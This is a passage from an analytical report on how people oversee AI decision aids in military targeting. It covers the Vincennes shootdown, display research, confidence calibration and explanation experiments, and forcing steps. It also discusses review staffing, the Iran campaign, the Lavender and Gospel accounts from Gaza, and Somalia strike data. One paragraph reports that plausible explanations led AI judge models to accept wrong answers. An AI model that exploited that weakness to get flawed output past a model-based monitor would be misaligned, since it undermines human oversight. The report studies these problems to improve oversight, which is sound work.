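Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify its displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy also started a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). In early simulations with existing equipment, experienced officers made some of the same errors as the Vincennes crew. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that the officers confused track 7003 with 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later. These findings count against blaming the shootdown on one unusually poor crew.

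Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, explain why a single reading is often not enough to judge a contact. An officer may need about a dozen kinds of data, and most of them fit both a threat and a harmless aircraft. An aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally no threat, and one below 10,000 feet is more suspicious, but the range between is ambiguous. Flight 655 spent its last two minutes in that range. The captain could not have learned much from its altitude alone, but a steady climb would have been evidence against an attack.

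The researchers decided that their display should not make the decision or filter much of the data. It should present what the ship already knew in a form that officers could use quickly. Morrison and colleagues describe these main parts:

- A track profile plots the contact's altitude against its distance from the ship and replays its history whenever an officer selects it. It also shows the reach of each side's weapons, so the officer can see whether the contact could fire on the ship yet.
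- A track summary gives speed, altitude, transponder codes and intelligence, with an arrow for rising, level or falling altitude.
- A "basis for assessment" panel lists the evidence for and against the current judgement, what is unknown, and what the officer has to assume in order to accept it. To call a contact a threat, for example, the officer may have to assume that it carries a weapon.
- A response manager sets out the planned actions along a timeline tied to the contact's distance. It shows when to warn, illuminate with radar or defend, and which of these steps the crew has already taken.
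- A map shows all the contacts, and a row of buttons along the bottom of the screen gives the main data for the most urgent ones. The order changes as priorities change, so that an officer absorbed in one contact notices another.

### Eight teams of experienced officers

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version with eight expert teams, each centred on a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, the subordinate who directs the ship's fighting. Every team played four crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios in a simulator, two with only the existing displays and two with the new display added. They balanced the order in which teams used the displays, so practice alone should not explain the results.

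With the new display, teams identified significantly more of the contacts that a separate panel of five experts considered critical. They did better early and midway through the scenarios but not at the end, perhaps because the dangerous contacts were obvious by then. The teams were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. They spent less time passing sensor data to each other by voice, and asked fewer questions to clarify a contact's speed, altitude or identity. They asked slightly more often which track an order referred to, although this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers thought that officers had become more precise about track numbers and were noticing when an order was ambiguous.

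The results are less helpful on false alarms, because the paper gives no figure for how often teams fired on harmless aircraft. The nearest measures are how many contacts they warned and how many they illuminated with radar, and the display made no difference to either. Some of the experts doubted that these measures meant much, because a commander who understands the situation may have good reason not to provoke an ambiguous contact. The officers thought the evidence panel would help them avoid attacking friendly or neutral aircraft, but that was their opinion. The experiment therefore shows that a better display helped officers recognise and answer real threats, but it does not show that the display would have stopped them from shooting down an airliner.

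The test also had only eight teams, and the researchers could not measure the effect of each part of the display separately. The tested version had no built-in map. It also included a panel that compared contacts with typical threats, which officers disliked and the designers later removed. However, the officers had years of practice with their old displays and very little with the new one, so the test may have understated its benefits.

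### Rules for a situation display

When a value matters because it is changing, the display should also show its recent history. An arrow beside the altitude takes almost no space and saves the operator from remembering the last number. History is particularly useful to someone who has been looking elsewhere, as the captain of the Vincennes had. Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015) used a simulation of maritime decisions to study a display of events over time and a table of recent changes. They note that both had proved useful in earlier research.

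A display should put the evidence against a label next to the label. For Flight 655, the tag "F-14" could have carried a note saying that a military code had been received only once, three minutes earlier, that a civilian code had been received since take-off, and that the aircraft was climbing. Such a note would show the officer what to check, which a confidence figure would not. In the TADMUS test, officers looked most often at the track summary, track profile and response manager, and found the evidence panel most useful when they had time. An officer with less than a minute may never open a separate panel, so the main view should show the strongest evidence against the label.

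An object should keep the same identifying number for as long as anyone might refer to it. If two systems give one object different numbers, the display can show both for a while, and the network should not reuse the discarded number during the same engagement. Letting operators select a contact by touching its symbol avoids errors in typing or remembering numbers. The display should also show where a label came from. On the Vincennes, one person's reading of one signal looked like an established fact once someone had typed "F-14" on the large screen.

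Operators should be able to quickly reach the raw data behind a label, including the place and time of each reading. If the supervisor's display had shown that the military code came from the airfield, he could have seen that it did not belong to an aircraft already miles away. A display also needs to draw attention to a reading that contradicts what people are saying, because operators may not check it themselves. The captain's adviser had the correct altitude available and didn't look.

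A display has limited room for the detail these rules require. Showing a full history and every piece of evidence for 50 contacts would recreate the clutter that Crowe complained about. A designer can show that detail only for contacts that someone may soon have to act on, and show the rest as plain symbols.

The Maven Smart System follows some of these rules. It draws its yellow boxes on the live imagery, so an analyst can inspect the object and not just a label. But the boxes mark only what the software has found, so the analyst has to notice any evidence against a detection. Combining many data sources also makes identities harder to manage. When the software merges several detections into one object, the analyst needs to know whether they came from separate sensors or from one repeated mistake, as with the F/A-18 in 2003. A marker from an old database can also look as current as one from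 live video.

Designers can test such choices on the maps that soldiers already use. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes a method that combines AI target recognition with simulated forces on the Tactical Awareness Kit, a map display. The method varies the uncertainty in the information and measures how well users understand the situation and make decisions. To test for the error made on the Vincennes, designers should include harmless contacts that look threatening at first and count how often users attack them.

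## Showing confidence and reasons

An aid that gives only its answer doesn't help an analyst decide which of a hundred new labels to doubt. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people looked for targets from a simulated drone while an AI coloured the sight red for a target and blue for anything else. Participants were right 87 to 90 percent of the time when the colour was correct, but only 50 to 61 percent when it was wrong. An aid can also show how likely it is to be right or give reasons for its answer, but experiments have often found that this doesn't lead to better decisions.

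### What a confidence figure means

A confidence figure is an aid's estimate of the chance that its own output is right, such as the 80 percent in "launcher, 80 percent". The figures are *calibrated* if they match the results over many cases, so that about 80 percent of the identifications marked 80 percent are right. A single case can't show whether the figures are calibrated, because even a calibrated aid gets about one in five of those identifications wrong.

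Suppose an aid has made 100 identifications, and an operator has time to check 30 and finds every error among them.

| | Marked 90% | Marked 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Identifications | 70 | 30 |
| Wrong, if the figures are calibrated | 7 | 12 |
| Errors found if all 30 checks go here | 3 | 12 |
| Errors left among all 100 | 16 | 7 |

The operator should check the 30 cases marked 60 percent. Checking 30 at random would find fewer than six errors on average. This advice assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If some of the cases marked 90 percent are strike nominations, where an error does ten times as much harm, the operator should check those first. Checking one prevents 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit of harm on average, compared with 0.4 for an ordinary case marked 60 percent.

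An overconfident aid leads the operator to underestimate how many errors remain after the checks. If only 80 percent of the cases marked 90 percent are right, the low group is still the best one to check, but 14 errors get through instead of the expected 7. Figures that rank the cases in the wrong order are worse. Good decoys might produce confident mistakes, so that 30 percent of the high group is wrong and only 20 percent of the low group. Checking the low group would then find 6 errors and miss 21. Calibration alone isn't enough. An aid that marked all 100 cases 81 percent would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the operator choose which cases to check. A buyer should therefore ask how accurate the figures are and how well they separate right outputs from wrong ones.

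*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that when an AI's confidence figures were too low, people rejected more of its good advice and so gained less accuracy from its help. Exaggerated figures can help people who would otherwise ignore good advice. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which people decided more accurately when the AI appeared more confident than it was. But exaggeration makes the figures less useful for choosing what to check, and operators who notice it may stop believing them. The 2025 paper's own method is more honest and also improved people's decisions. It starts with a calibrated model and adjusts the figures using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities.

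The confidence figures that many AI models produce need correction before they are meaningful. Developers can compare a model's figures with how often it is right on cases it wasn't trained on, and rescale them to fit. But the correction holds only for similar cases. Figures calibrated on clear desert imagery may be far too high in fog or in a forest, and a software update can also make them inaccurate, so a force has to repeat the comparison whenever the conditions or the model change.

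### Does displaying uncertainty help?

The best evidence for showing an AI's uncertainty comes from *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023). Marusich works at the US Army's research laboratory, though the tasks were civilian. In the first experiment, 445 online participants each judged 40 people from a table of facts, predicting whether they had a high income, were a good credit risk or would pass a course. Some participants worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw its uncertainty. The AI's prediction made people much more accurate, and showing the uncertainty added a small further gain that was only just statistically significant. Showing the uncertainty also made people's confidence in their answers a better guide to whether they were right, and it didn't slow them down.

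A second experiment, with 600 people, compared showing the uncertainty as a single value or a range, and as a needle or a pattern of dots. None of these choices made a measurable difference. Designers can probably spend less time on how the gauge looks and more on making sure its reading is right.

The confidence figures in these experiments were unusually good. For each case, the researchers ran the model on 100 slightly altered copies to see how much its answer varied. They checked the resulting probabilities with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0). A prediction of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. This check requires the correct answers, and the researchers say that without them their method would be "reckless and naive". An analyst looking at a new satellite image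 doesn't have the correct answer, so the confidence figures from an aid used in the field will usually be worse.

Language models add another choice, because one answer can contain several claims that are not equally certain. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions. Each came with an answer from a language model, which was wrong half the time. Participants could click on the model's links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw it at one of three levels of detail:

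- A single score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers but didn't significantly change how often they agreed with the AI.
- Scores for each step of the argument, in a diagram of supporting and opposing points, reduced checking. People clicked on links for 32 percent of the questions, compared with 56 percent in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25 percent compared with 34.
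- Shading on individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 percent.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without outside sources, but accuracy did not change significantly in any group, and ranged from 62 to 66 percent. One participant explained the lack of checking by saying that the AI seemed "to summarize all key information". An intelligence analyst who reads a tidy diagram of an argument could likewise feel no need to open the sources.

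The two studies are compatible because they tested confidence figures of different quality. Marusich and colleagues checked their figures against the correct answers, while Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the figures that current methods produce, including their overconfidence in wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues also used a small model, GPT-4o mini, and questions so hard that even people who checked carefully could fail.

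### Four kinds of explanation

"Explanation" covers several kinds of information, which an operator can use in different ways. The table shows what each might look like when software labels a vehicle as a missile launcher.

| Kind | Example | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Source evidence | The original image with its time and place, and the report that mentions a launcher | Whether the sources support the label |
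| Feature highlight | A coloured patch over the part of the image that most affected the label | Whether the software used the vehicle or the background |
| Written rationale | "The length and raised tubes are typical of a launcher" | Each claim, if the operator can find the tubes |
| Known weakness | "Often mistakes crane trucks for launchers" | Whether this case is of that type |

For language models, showing sources has the clearest support. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. Broken or irrelevant links presumably wouldn't help in the same way, though some of Villavicencio's participants took broken links as a sign that the model was unreliable. The 2025 study also found that users can take contradictions within an explanation as a warning, so designers shouldn't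 have the software hide them.

A warning about a known weakness should name the conditions in which it occurs, because a general warning that AI makes mistakes is not enough. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that users have to recognise the situations in which a system is unreliable, and a specific warning such as "poor in fog" lets an analyst do that. Such statements also have to be true, because users act on them, as the West Point cadets did when they heard how well an adviser had been tested.

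### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested AI explanations on 1,626 people in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020, published at a conference in 2021). Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that blindly following it would not be the best strategy. Everyone with AI help saw its answer and a confidence figure. Some also saw an explanation, either highlights on the most influential words in a review or a short written argument for an LSAT answer.

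Seeing the AI's answer and confidence made people more accurate. On beer reviews they scored 89 percent, compared with 82 percent for people alone and 84 percent for the AI alone. When highlights were added to explain the answer, they scored 88 percent, and none of the explanations significantly improved accuracy further on any task. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, explanations increased accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and seeing them may have taught participants to be careful.

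Bansal and colleagues also tried an explanation that changed with the AI's confidence. When confidence was low, the display also showed the case for the AI's second choice. People then agreed with the doubtful answers less often, but their final accuracy didn't improve, perhaps because they couldn't work out the right answers themselves.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, got a better result with mazes. Across five experiments, 731 people had to pick the real exit from four, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80 percent. Some also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze. The route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

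In small and medium mazes, the drawn route did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced this overreliance, and people were also more accurate. Solving a maze that size takes a long search, but checking a drawn route only requires following the line and looking for walls. Giving the same route in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, because people still had to trace it themselves. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

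Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results much as Dell'Acqua explained the recruiters' behaviour, arguing that people check when it seems worth the effort. By this account, highlighted words in a review don't help because readers must still read the review to know whether the highlights are misleading. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation is useful only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes that easy.

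The results from the beer reviews and the mazes are therefore mostly consistent. An explanation helps when it lets the operator check more quickly whether the output is true, and does harm when it only makes the output more convincing. In the worked table, for example, if linked images cut the time for each check to a third, the same operator could check 90 identifications instead of 30 and find 18 of the 19 errors.

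But the mazes favoured explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A real aid may give a wrong label with nothing visibly wrong in its highlight, or cite a genuine report about a different truck. The designer has to find out whether the aid's mistakes show up in its explanations.

### Fluent reasons from language models

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. A language model's arguments for or against an answer shifted the ratings, even though people need no expert help with common sense.

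The Army laboratory's researchers then tested whether such reasons improve decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people the income and course-passing tasks with predictions from GPT-4o, which was right about 70 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. No explanation significantly changed participants' accuracy. The neutral one significantly increased how often people followed the AI, and much of the extra reliance in the explanation groups seemed to be on wrong predictions. Telling the model to avoid persuasive language therefore does not remove the risk that people will follow its wrong predictions.

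The strongest evidence for written rationales comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten LSAT questions with ChatGPT-5's answers, chosen so that six were right and four wrong.

| | Answer only | Answer and AI's rationale | Answer and probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 62.5% | 89.2% | 55.0% |
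| Corrected wrong answers | 27.5% | 47.5% | 35.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% | 47.0% |

Showing the rationale both raised the error-catch rate and lowered the false-override rate. Showing the probabilities helped little, perhaps because the model often gave wrong answers very high probabilities.

The same kind of help failed on visual puzzles, where 100 students looked for the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Students given a written rationale corrected 16 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 38 percent for those given probabilities, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. In a smaller study with 27 students, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37 to 50 percent. Reading or viewing an explanation afterwards made the students more confident but no more accurate.

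Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal arguments are better suited to verbal problems. This fits the idea of verification, because an LSAT question contains all the facts needed to test the argument, while the reader of a puzzle explanation has to translate words back into shapes. But the studies also used different models and had only 20 people in each group, so they can't establish the cause. For a military aid, the LSAT result is most relevant to tasks such as checking a draft plan against written orders, while a paragraph about a blurred vehicle is more like the puzzle explanations.

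A second AI model is not a safe substitute for the operator's check. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that grade other models' answers. When wrong answers came with plausible explanations, the rejection rate fell by 12 to 14 percentage points. With an explanation attached, a judge accepted more than a third of the answers it had labelled "definitely incorrect" without one. A designer who uses a second model as a checker should give it the evidence but not the first model's argument.

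The safer design for operators links every factual claim in a rationale to the image or report behind it, with the time and place, and shows evidence against the conclusion alongside. Designers should test these links on bad recommendations as well as good ones, as with the source data in the Israeli experiment.

### Does agreement show calibrated trust?

Many of these experiments aim for calibrated trust, but critics object that researchers often measure it badly. Benk and Sokol note that studies have used how often people follow an AI to measure both trust and appropriate reliance. If an aid gets 90 of 100 two-choice questions right, one operator might reject the 10 wrong answers while another rejects 10 right ones. Both would agree with the aid 90 percent of the time, but the first would get every question right and the second would get 20 wrong.

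Questionnaires also have problems as a measure of trust. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes software that compared users' trust with an AI's benchmark score and adjusted its behaviour to close the gap. Before the first exchange, it classed every user as trusting the AI too little. The gap arose at least partly because the two measures aren't comparable.

One reply is to keep the idea of appropriate reliance but measure it better. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define it as telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference, so studies must report results separately for right and wrong advice. They found 22 studies that met this standard. Seven reported that the features designers added improved appropriate reliance, five reported that they made it worse, and six reported no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so they are weak evidence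 about trained analysts.

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, instead measure what misplaced trust costs:

*T* = *G* − *g*

Here *G* is the total reward from the best possible decisions and *g* is the reward from the decisions actually made. With one point for each right answer, the operator who rejected the aid's incorrect advice has *T* = 0 and the other has *T* = 20, although they agreed with the aid equally often. The rewards can also reflect that a wrong strike is worse than a missed one. One flaw in the measure is that it counts the loss as misplaced trust when the operator and the aid are both wrong, even though trusting either would have given the same result.

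Scoring by results can also be unfair to an operator who follows a highly reliable aid on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Fok distinguishes judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by strategy, meaning whether following the aid was the better choice at the time. A force needs to judge outcomes to count its mistakes, and strategy to decide whether to retrain the operator who made them.

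Benk and Sokol reply that better formulas suit only well-defined problems. They add that an aid can change its user's goals, and therefore how the user judges its advice. A planner who asks for the fastest route may start to treat speed as the aim and so rate the aid's advice as excellent, even though the commander cared more about keeping the force hidden.

Confidence figures also suit only well-defined problems. A recommendation such as "Withdraw to the river, 70 percent" can't be calibrated without a large set of comparable withdrawals and an agreed definition of success, and no staff has either. For such decisions, an aid can more usefully list the assumptions behind each plan, so that the staff can check them against intelligence where possible and debate the rest.

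## Setting the approval step and its pace

Sources and confidence figures help only if the operator looks at them before approving. If the label, the reasons for it and the approve button all appear together, a busy officer can finish a case in one click. A *forcing step* is a required action that makes the operator think before accepting advice. A targeting aid could use four kinds:

- Own judgement first: the analyst records what the object is before seeing the software's label. If the software also found the object, it can draw the box and hold back the label.
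- Delayed advice: the label appears only after a fixed wait.
- A second source: the approve button stays locked until the analyst cites evidence that the aid did not use.
- A counter-case: the analyst writes down the best reason to think the label is wrong, and someone has to answer it.

### What forcing steps gain and cost

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested forcing steps on 199 online workers. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. The table gives the results for choosing the ingredient, with ratings from 1 to 5.

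| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing steps made people more than three times as likely to catch the AI's errors, but people working without AI did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72 percent to 67. In every 100 questions, the forcing steps prevented about five mistakes and added about four. That trade-off is good for strike nominations but could be bad for missile warnings.

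Users found the forcing steps significantly more complex, while the small drops in trust and liking could be due to chance. But participants who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a military that chooses between designs by user ratings may pick the one whose users catch the fewest errors. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another. They helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than they helped others. When the AI was wrong, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy hard thinking. Among the rest, it rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not statistically significant.

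The experiment lasted about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether a forcing step still works after months of shifts, when analysts may have learned to type whatever unlocks the button. Each kind of forcing step also has its own weakness in military use.

People who record their own judgement before seeing advice may still abandon it. The West Point cadets and the civilians in the aircraft experiment all answered first, yet some switched to a wrong answer when the adviser gave one. An aid that shows its label from the start may do worse. A delay helps only if the analyst uses it to study the image, and a Patriot crew with one minute to decide doesn't have time for one.

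A second source is useful only if it could have disagreed with the first. In 2003, two Patriot batteries reported the same non-existent missile, and the crews took the second report as confirmation. The approval form should therefore include a field for where the second source got its information.

Showing a counter-case may not improve the decision. Bansal and colleagues displayed one, and it did not make people more accurate. When an officer on the Vincennes called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, the captain responded only by raising a hand. A rule that someone must answer the objection would at least have required that person to give a reason.

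### How many reviewers a day of targets needs

A forcing step needs time, and the number of targets determines how much there is. The number of reviewers is

targets × minutes per target ÷ (60 × hours per shift)

The figures below are illustrations, not reports of what any force does. They assume eight-hour shifts without breaks.

| Targets in 24 hours | Time for each | Person-hours | Reviewers |
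|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 20 minutes | 333 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 20 minutes from each of two people | 667 | 84 |
| 5,000 | 20 minutes | 1,667 | 209 |

The 42 reviewers would work in three shifts, with 14 on duty at a time. That is enough only if targets arrive evenly. If half of a day's targets arrive within six hours, 28 reviewers must be on duty. With only 14, either the time for each target drops to about ten minutes or the queue grows.

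Commanders often have a fixed staff instead. Twenty reviewers, about the size of the Maven cell in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, could spend just under ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, but less than two minutes on each of 5,000. A commander who wants them to spend 20 minutes on each target has to limit the list to 480 a day. Without such a limit, the number of targets the software produces determines the review time, without anyone having decided that two minutes is enough.

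Forcing steps take little time compared with a full review. A 30-second delay on each of 1,000 targets adds about eight person-hours, which one more reviewer could cover. But if the whole check lasts only 20 seconds, the same delay more than doubles its length, and staff under pressure will want to remove the delay.

### The pace in Iran

Klare reports that, by the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, puts the total at 13,500 strikes and writes that Maven supported almost all of them, though "supported" could mean anything from displaying a map to proposing the target.

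The average was about 340 targets a day. Fifteen people could review that many in a day, spending 20 minutes on each, and the US military could easily provide them. The pace alone therefore does not prove that reviews were either hasty or careful. Planners had prepared many of the targets in advance, which weakens the case that reviews were hasty, but the first day had about 1,000 targets, far more than the average. Knowing how long reviewers spent on each target would settle much of this argument.

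Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Klare reports that officials also value quick reselection of targets because it keeps Iran from rebuilding what it has lost. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London policy institute, worries that approval could become "a mere formality". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses gave Congress a similar warning in September. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan wants operators, commanders and lawyers to document their decisions so that outsiders can review them. Such records would be more useful if they included the time spent and the evidence opened, because a signature alone doesn't show whether the review took 20 seconds or 20 minutes.

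More review time helps only if the reviewer can get better evidence. Outdated intelligence was probably to blame for the strike on the school in Minab, and spending longer on the same outdated record would not have corrected the error.

### Gospel and Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) gives the most detailed public account of a fast approval procedure, in the Gaza war. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war, and Israel's military denies much of it.

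They described two main systems. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings that militants are said to use. It generates targets "almost automatically", according to an earlier +972 investigation that The Conversation cites. Lavender marks people. It learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scores almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people.

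The officers said that approval worked like this:

1. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that it was right about 90 percent of the time.
2. The army then let officers adopt its lists without checking the raw intelligence or why the system had chosen each person.
3. For a suspected junior militant, an officer confirmed only that the target was a man, since the armed groups were thought to have no women in their ranks. One officer said this took about 20 seconds.
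4. Another system, called Where's Daddy?, signalled when the person had come home. Aircraft could then bomb the house, subject to an assessment of the expected civilian deaths. Two officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 such deaths for a junior militant.

The IDF, Israel's military, says it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It describes the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. An article in the AI Incident Database reports that the military had earlier acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

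Outsiders can't settle the dispute. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' claims, and Kahn and colleagues doubt that operators had only seconds. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also notes that outsiders lack access to the systems, but says the evidence suggests that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The military's description of its rules does not by itself disprove the officers' account, because practice can be hurried despite a written directive.

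If that account is right, checking all 37,000 people would have taken about 206 person-hours at 20 seconds each, compared with more than 12,000 at 20 minutes each. But one officer said a common mistake arose when a militant gave his phone to his son, his older brother or another man. Confirming that the target was male could never catch this mistake, however long the check took. A required check is useful only if it can catch the mistakes the aid typically makes.

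A 10 percent error rate would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were marked wrongly, although not everyone marked was attacked. The real rate could have been higher because, according to the officer +972 calls B., they attacked people with lower scores on days without enough targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 people scored above the original threshold and 10 percent of them were wrongly marked. Lowering the threshold adds 17,000 people, of whom 30 percent are wrongly marked. The overall error rate is then 19 percent, almost twice what the sample found, so each new threshold needs a new sample.

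### Biased operators or an ordered procedure?

The officers knew that the system made mistakes, and they said the army had asked them to treat its output essentially as an order, so most of what they described was not automation bias in the ordinary sense. Commanders had accepted the error rate and decided which checks to require. People also chose the threshold, as the head of an Israeli military AI centre said in a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained: "We rank the results and determine the threshold". In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) also holds the institution responsible for American errors.

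Some of the officers defended the procedure. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The Israeli experiment supports his concern about emotion, since participants who felt more vengeful approved more strikes. But B. also said that superiors shouted at his unit to bring more targets. Even when a machine does the scoring, angry or impatient people can set the score needed to make someone a target, and changing that threshold affects thousands of cases at once.

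Commanders can be complacent as well. B. recalled that his colleagues checked the output at first, then stopped once the system seemed right most of the time. An analyst who did this alone would be showing automation bias, but by B.'s account, skipping the checks became the protocol in Gaza.

To tell whether reviewers approve too many targets by their own judgement or under orders, an investigator can ask whether they could open the raw intelligence, whether they had authority to reject a target, and what happened when they rejected one. Reviewers who are free to decide will usually differ in how often they reject, and a forcing step may help those who reject too little. If everyone approves everything because of an order, the order has to change. Hudson proposes a rule, binding on commanders, that would require the military to pause after grave civilian harm, allow an independent audit and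 account for the harm publicly.

### When every target is lawful

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, two Israeli legal scholars, raise an objection that even perfect reviews would not answer. The law of war never obliges a force to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike more targets. Shereshevsky calls this "restraint" and argues that decision aids erode it by removing that last limit.

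He gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. Over a year, the AI would find more than 180 times as many. Even if reviewers correctly approved each target, the total destruction could still become enormous, because they judge one strike at a time.

Shany and Shereshevsky suggest tightening the rule on proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Strikes that rely on decision aids could be presumed illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm, or lawful only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that someone would have to define a high-value target, and that the defender might respond by moving more of its forces in among civilians.

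The argument is theoretical, as he says. Nobody knows whether a state in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without these aids or would use all the human capacity it had. A commander can still act on the argument by deciding, before the software fills the list, what the campaign needs to achieve and how many strikes that justifies.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Early US operations in Somalia provide some data on what happens when an aid is introduced. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, for the two years before and the two years after Maven was introduced there in December 2017. The figures are from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The last row is calculated by simple division.

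| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 79 deaths. The shares in the third row correspond to about 9 harmful strikes before and 31 after. With numbers this small, chance could easily explain the difference between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5.

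The comparison can't show that Maven caused the rise. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, but his administration loosened those rules and let lower-level commanders approve strikes. These changes alone could have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike.

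The counts are uncertain too. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria can lead trackers to attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. Official figures may undercount by a wider margin. The Intercept (2020) reported that in early 2020 US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian deaths from hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade.

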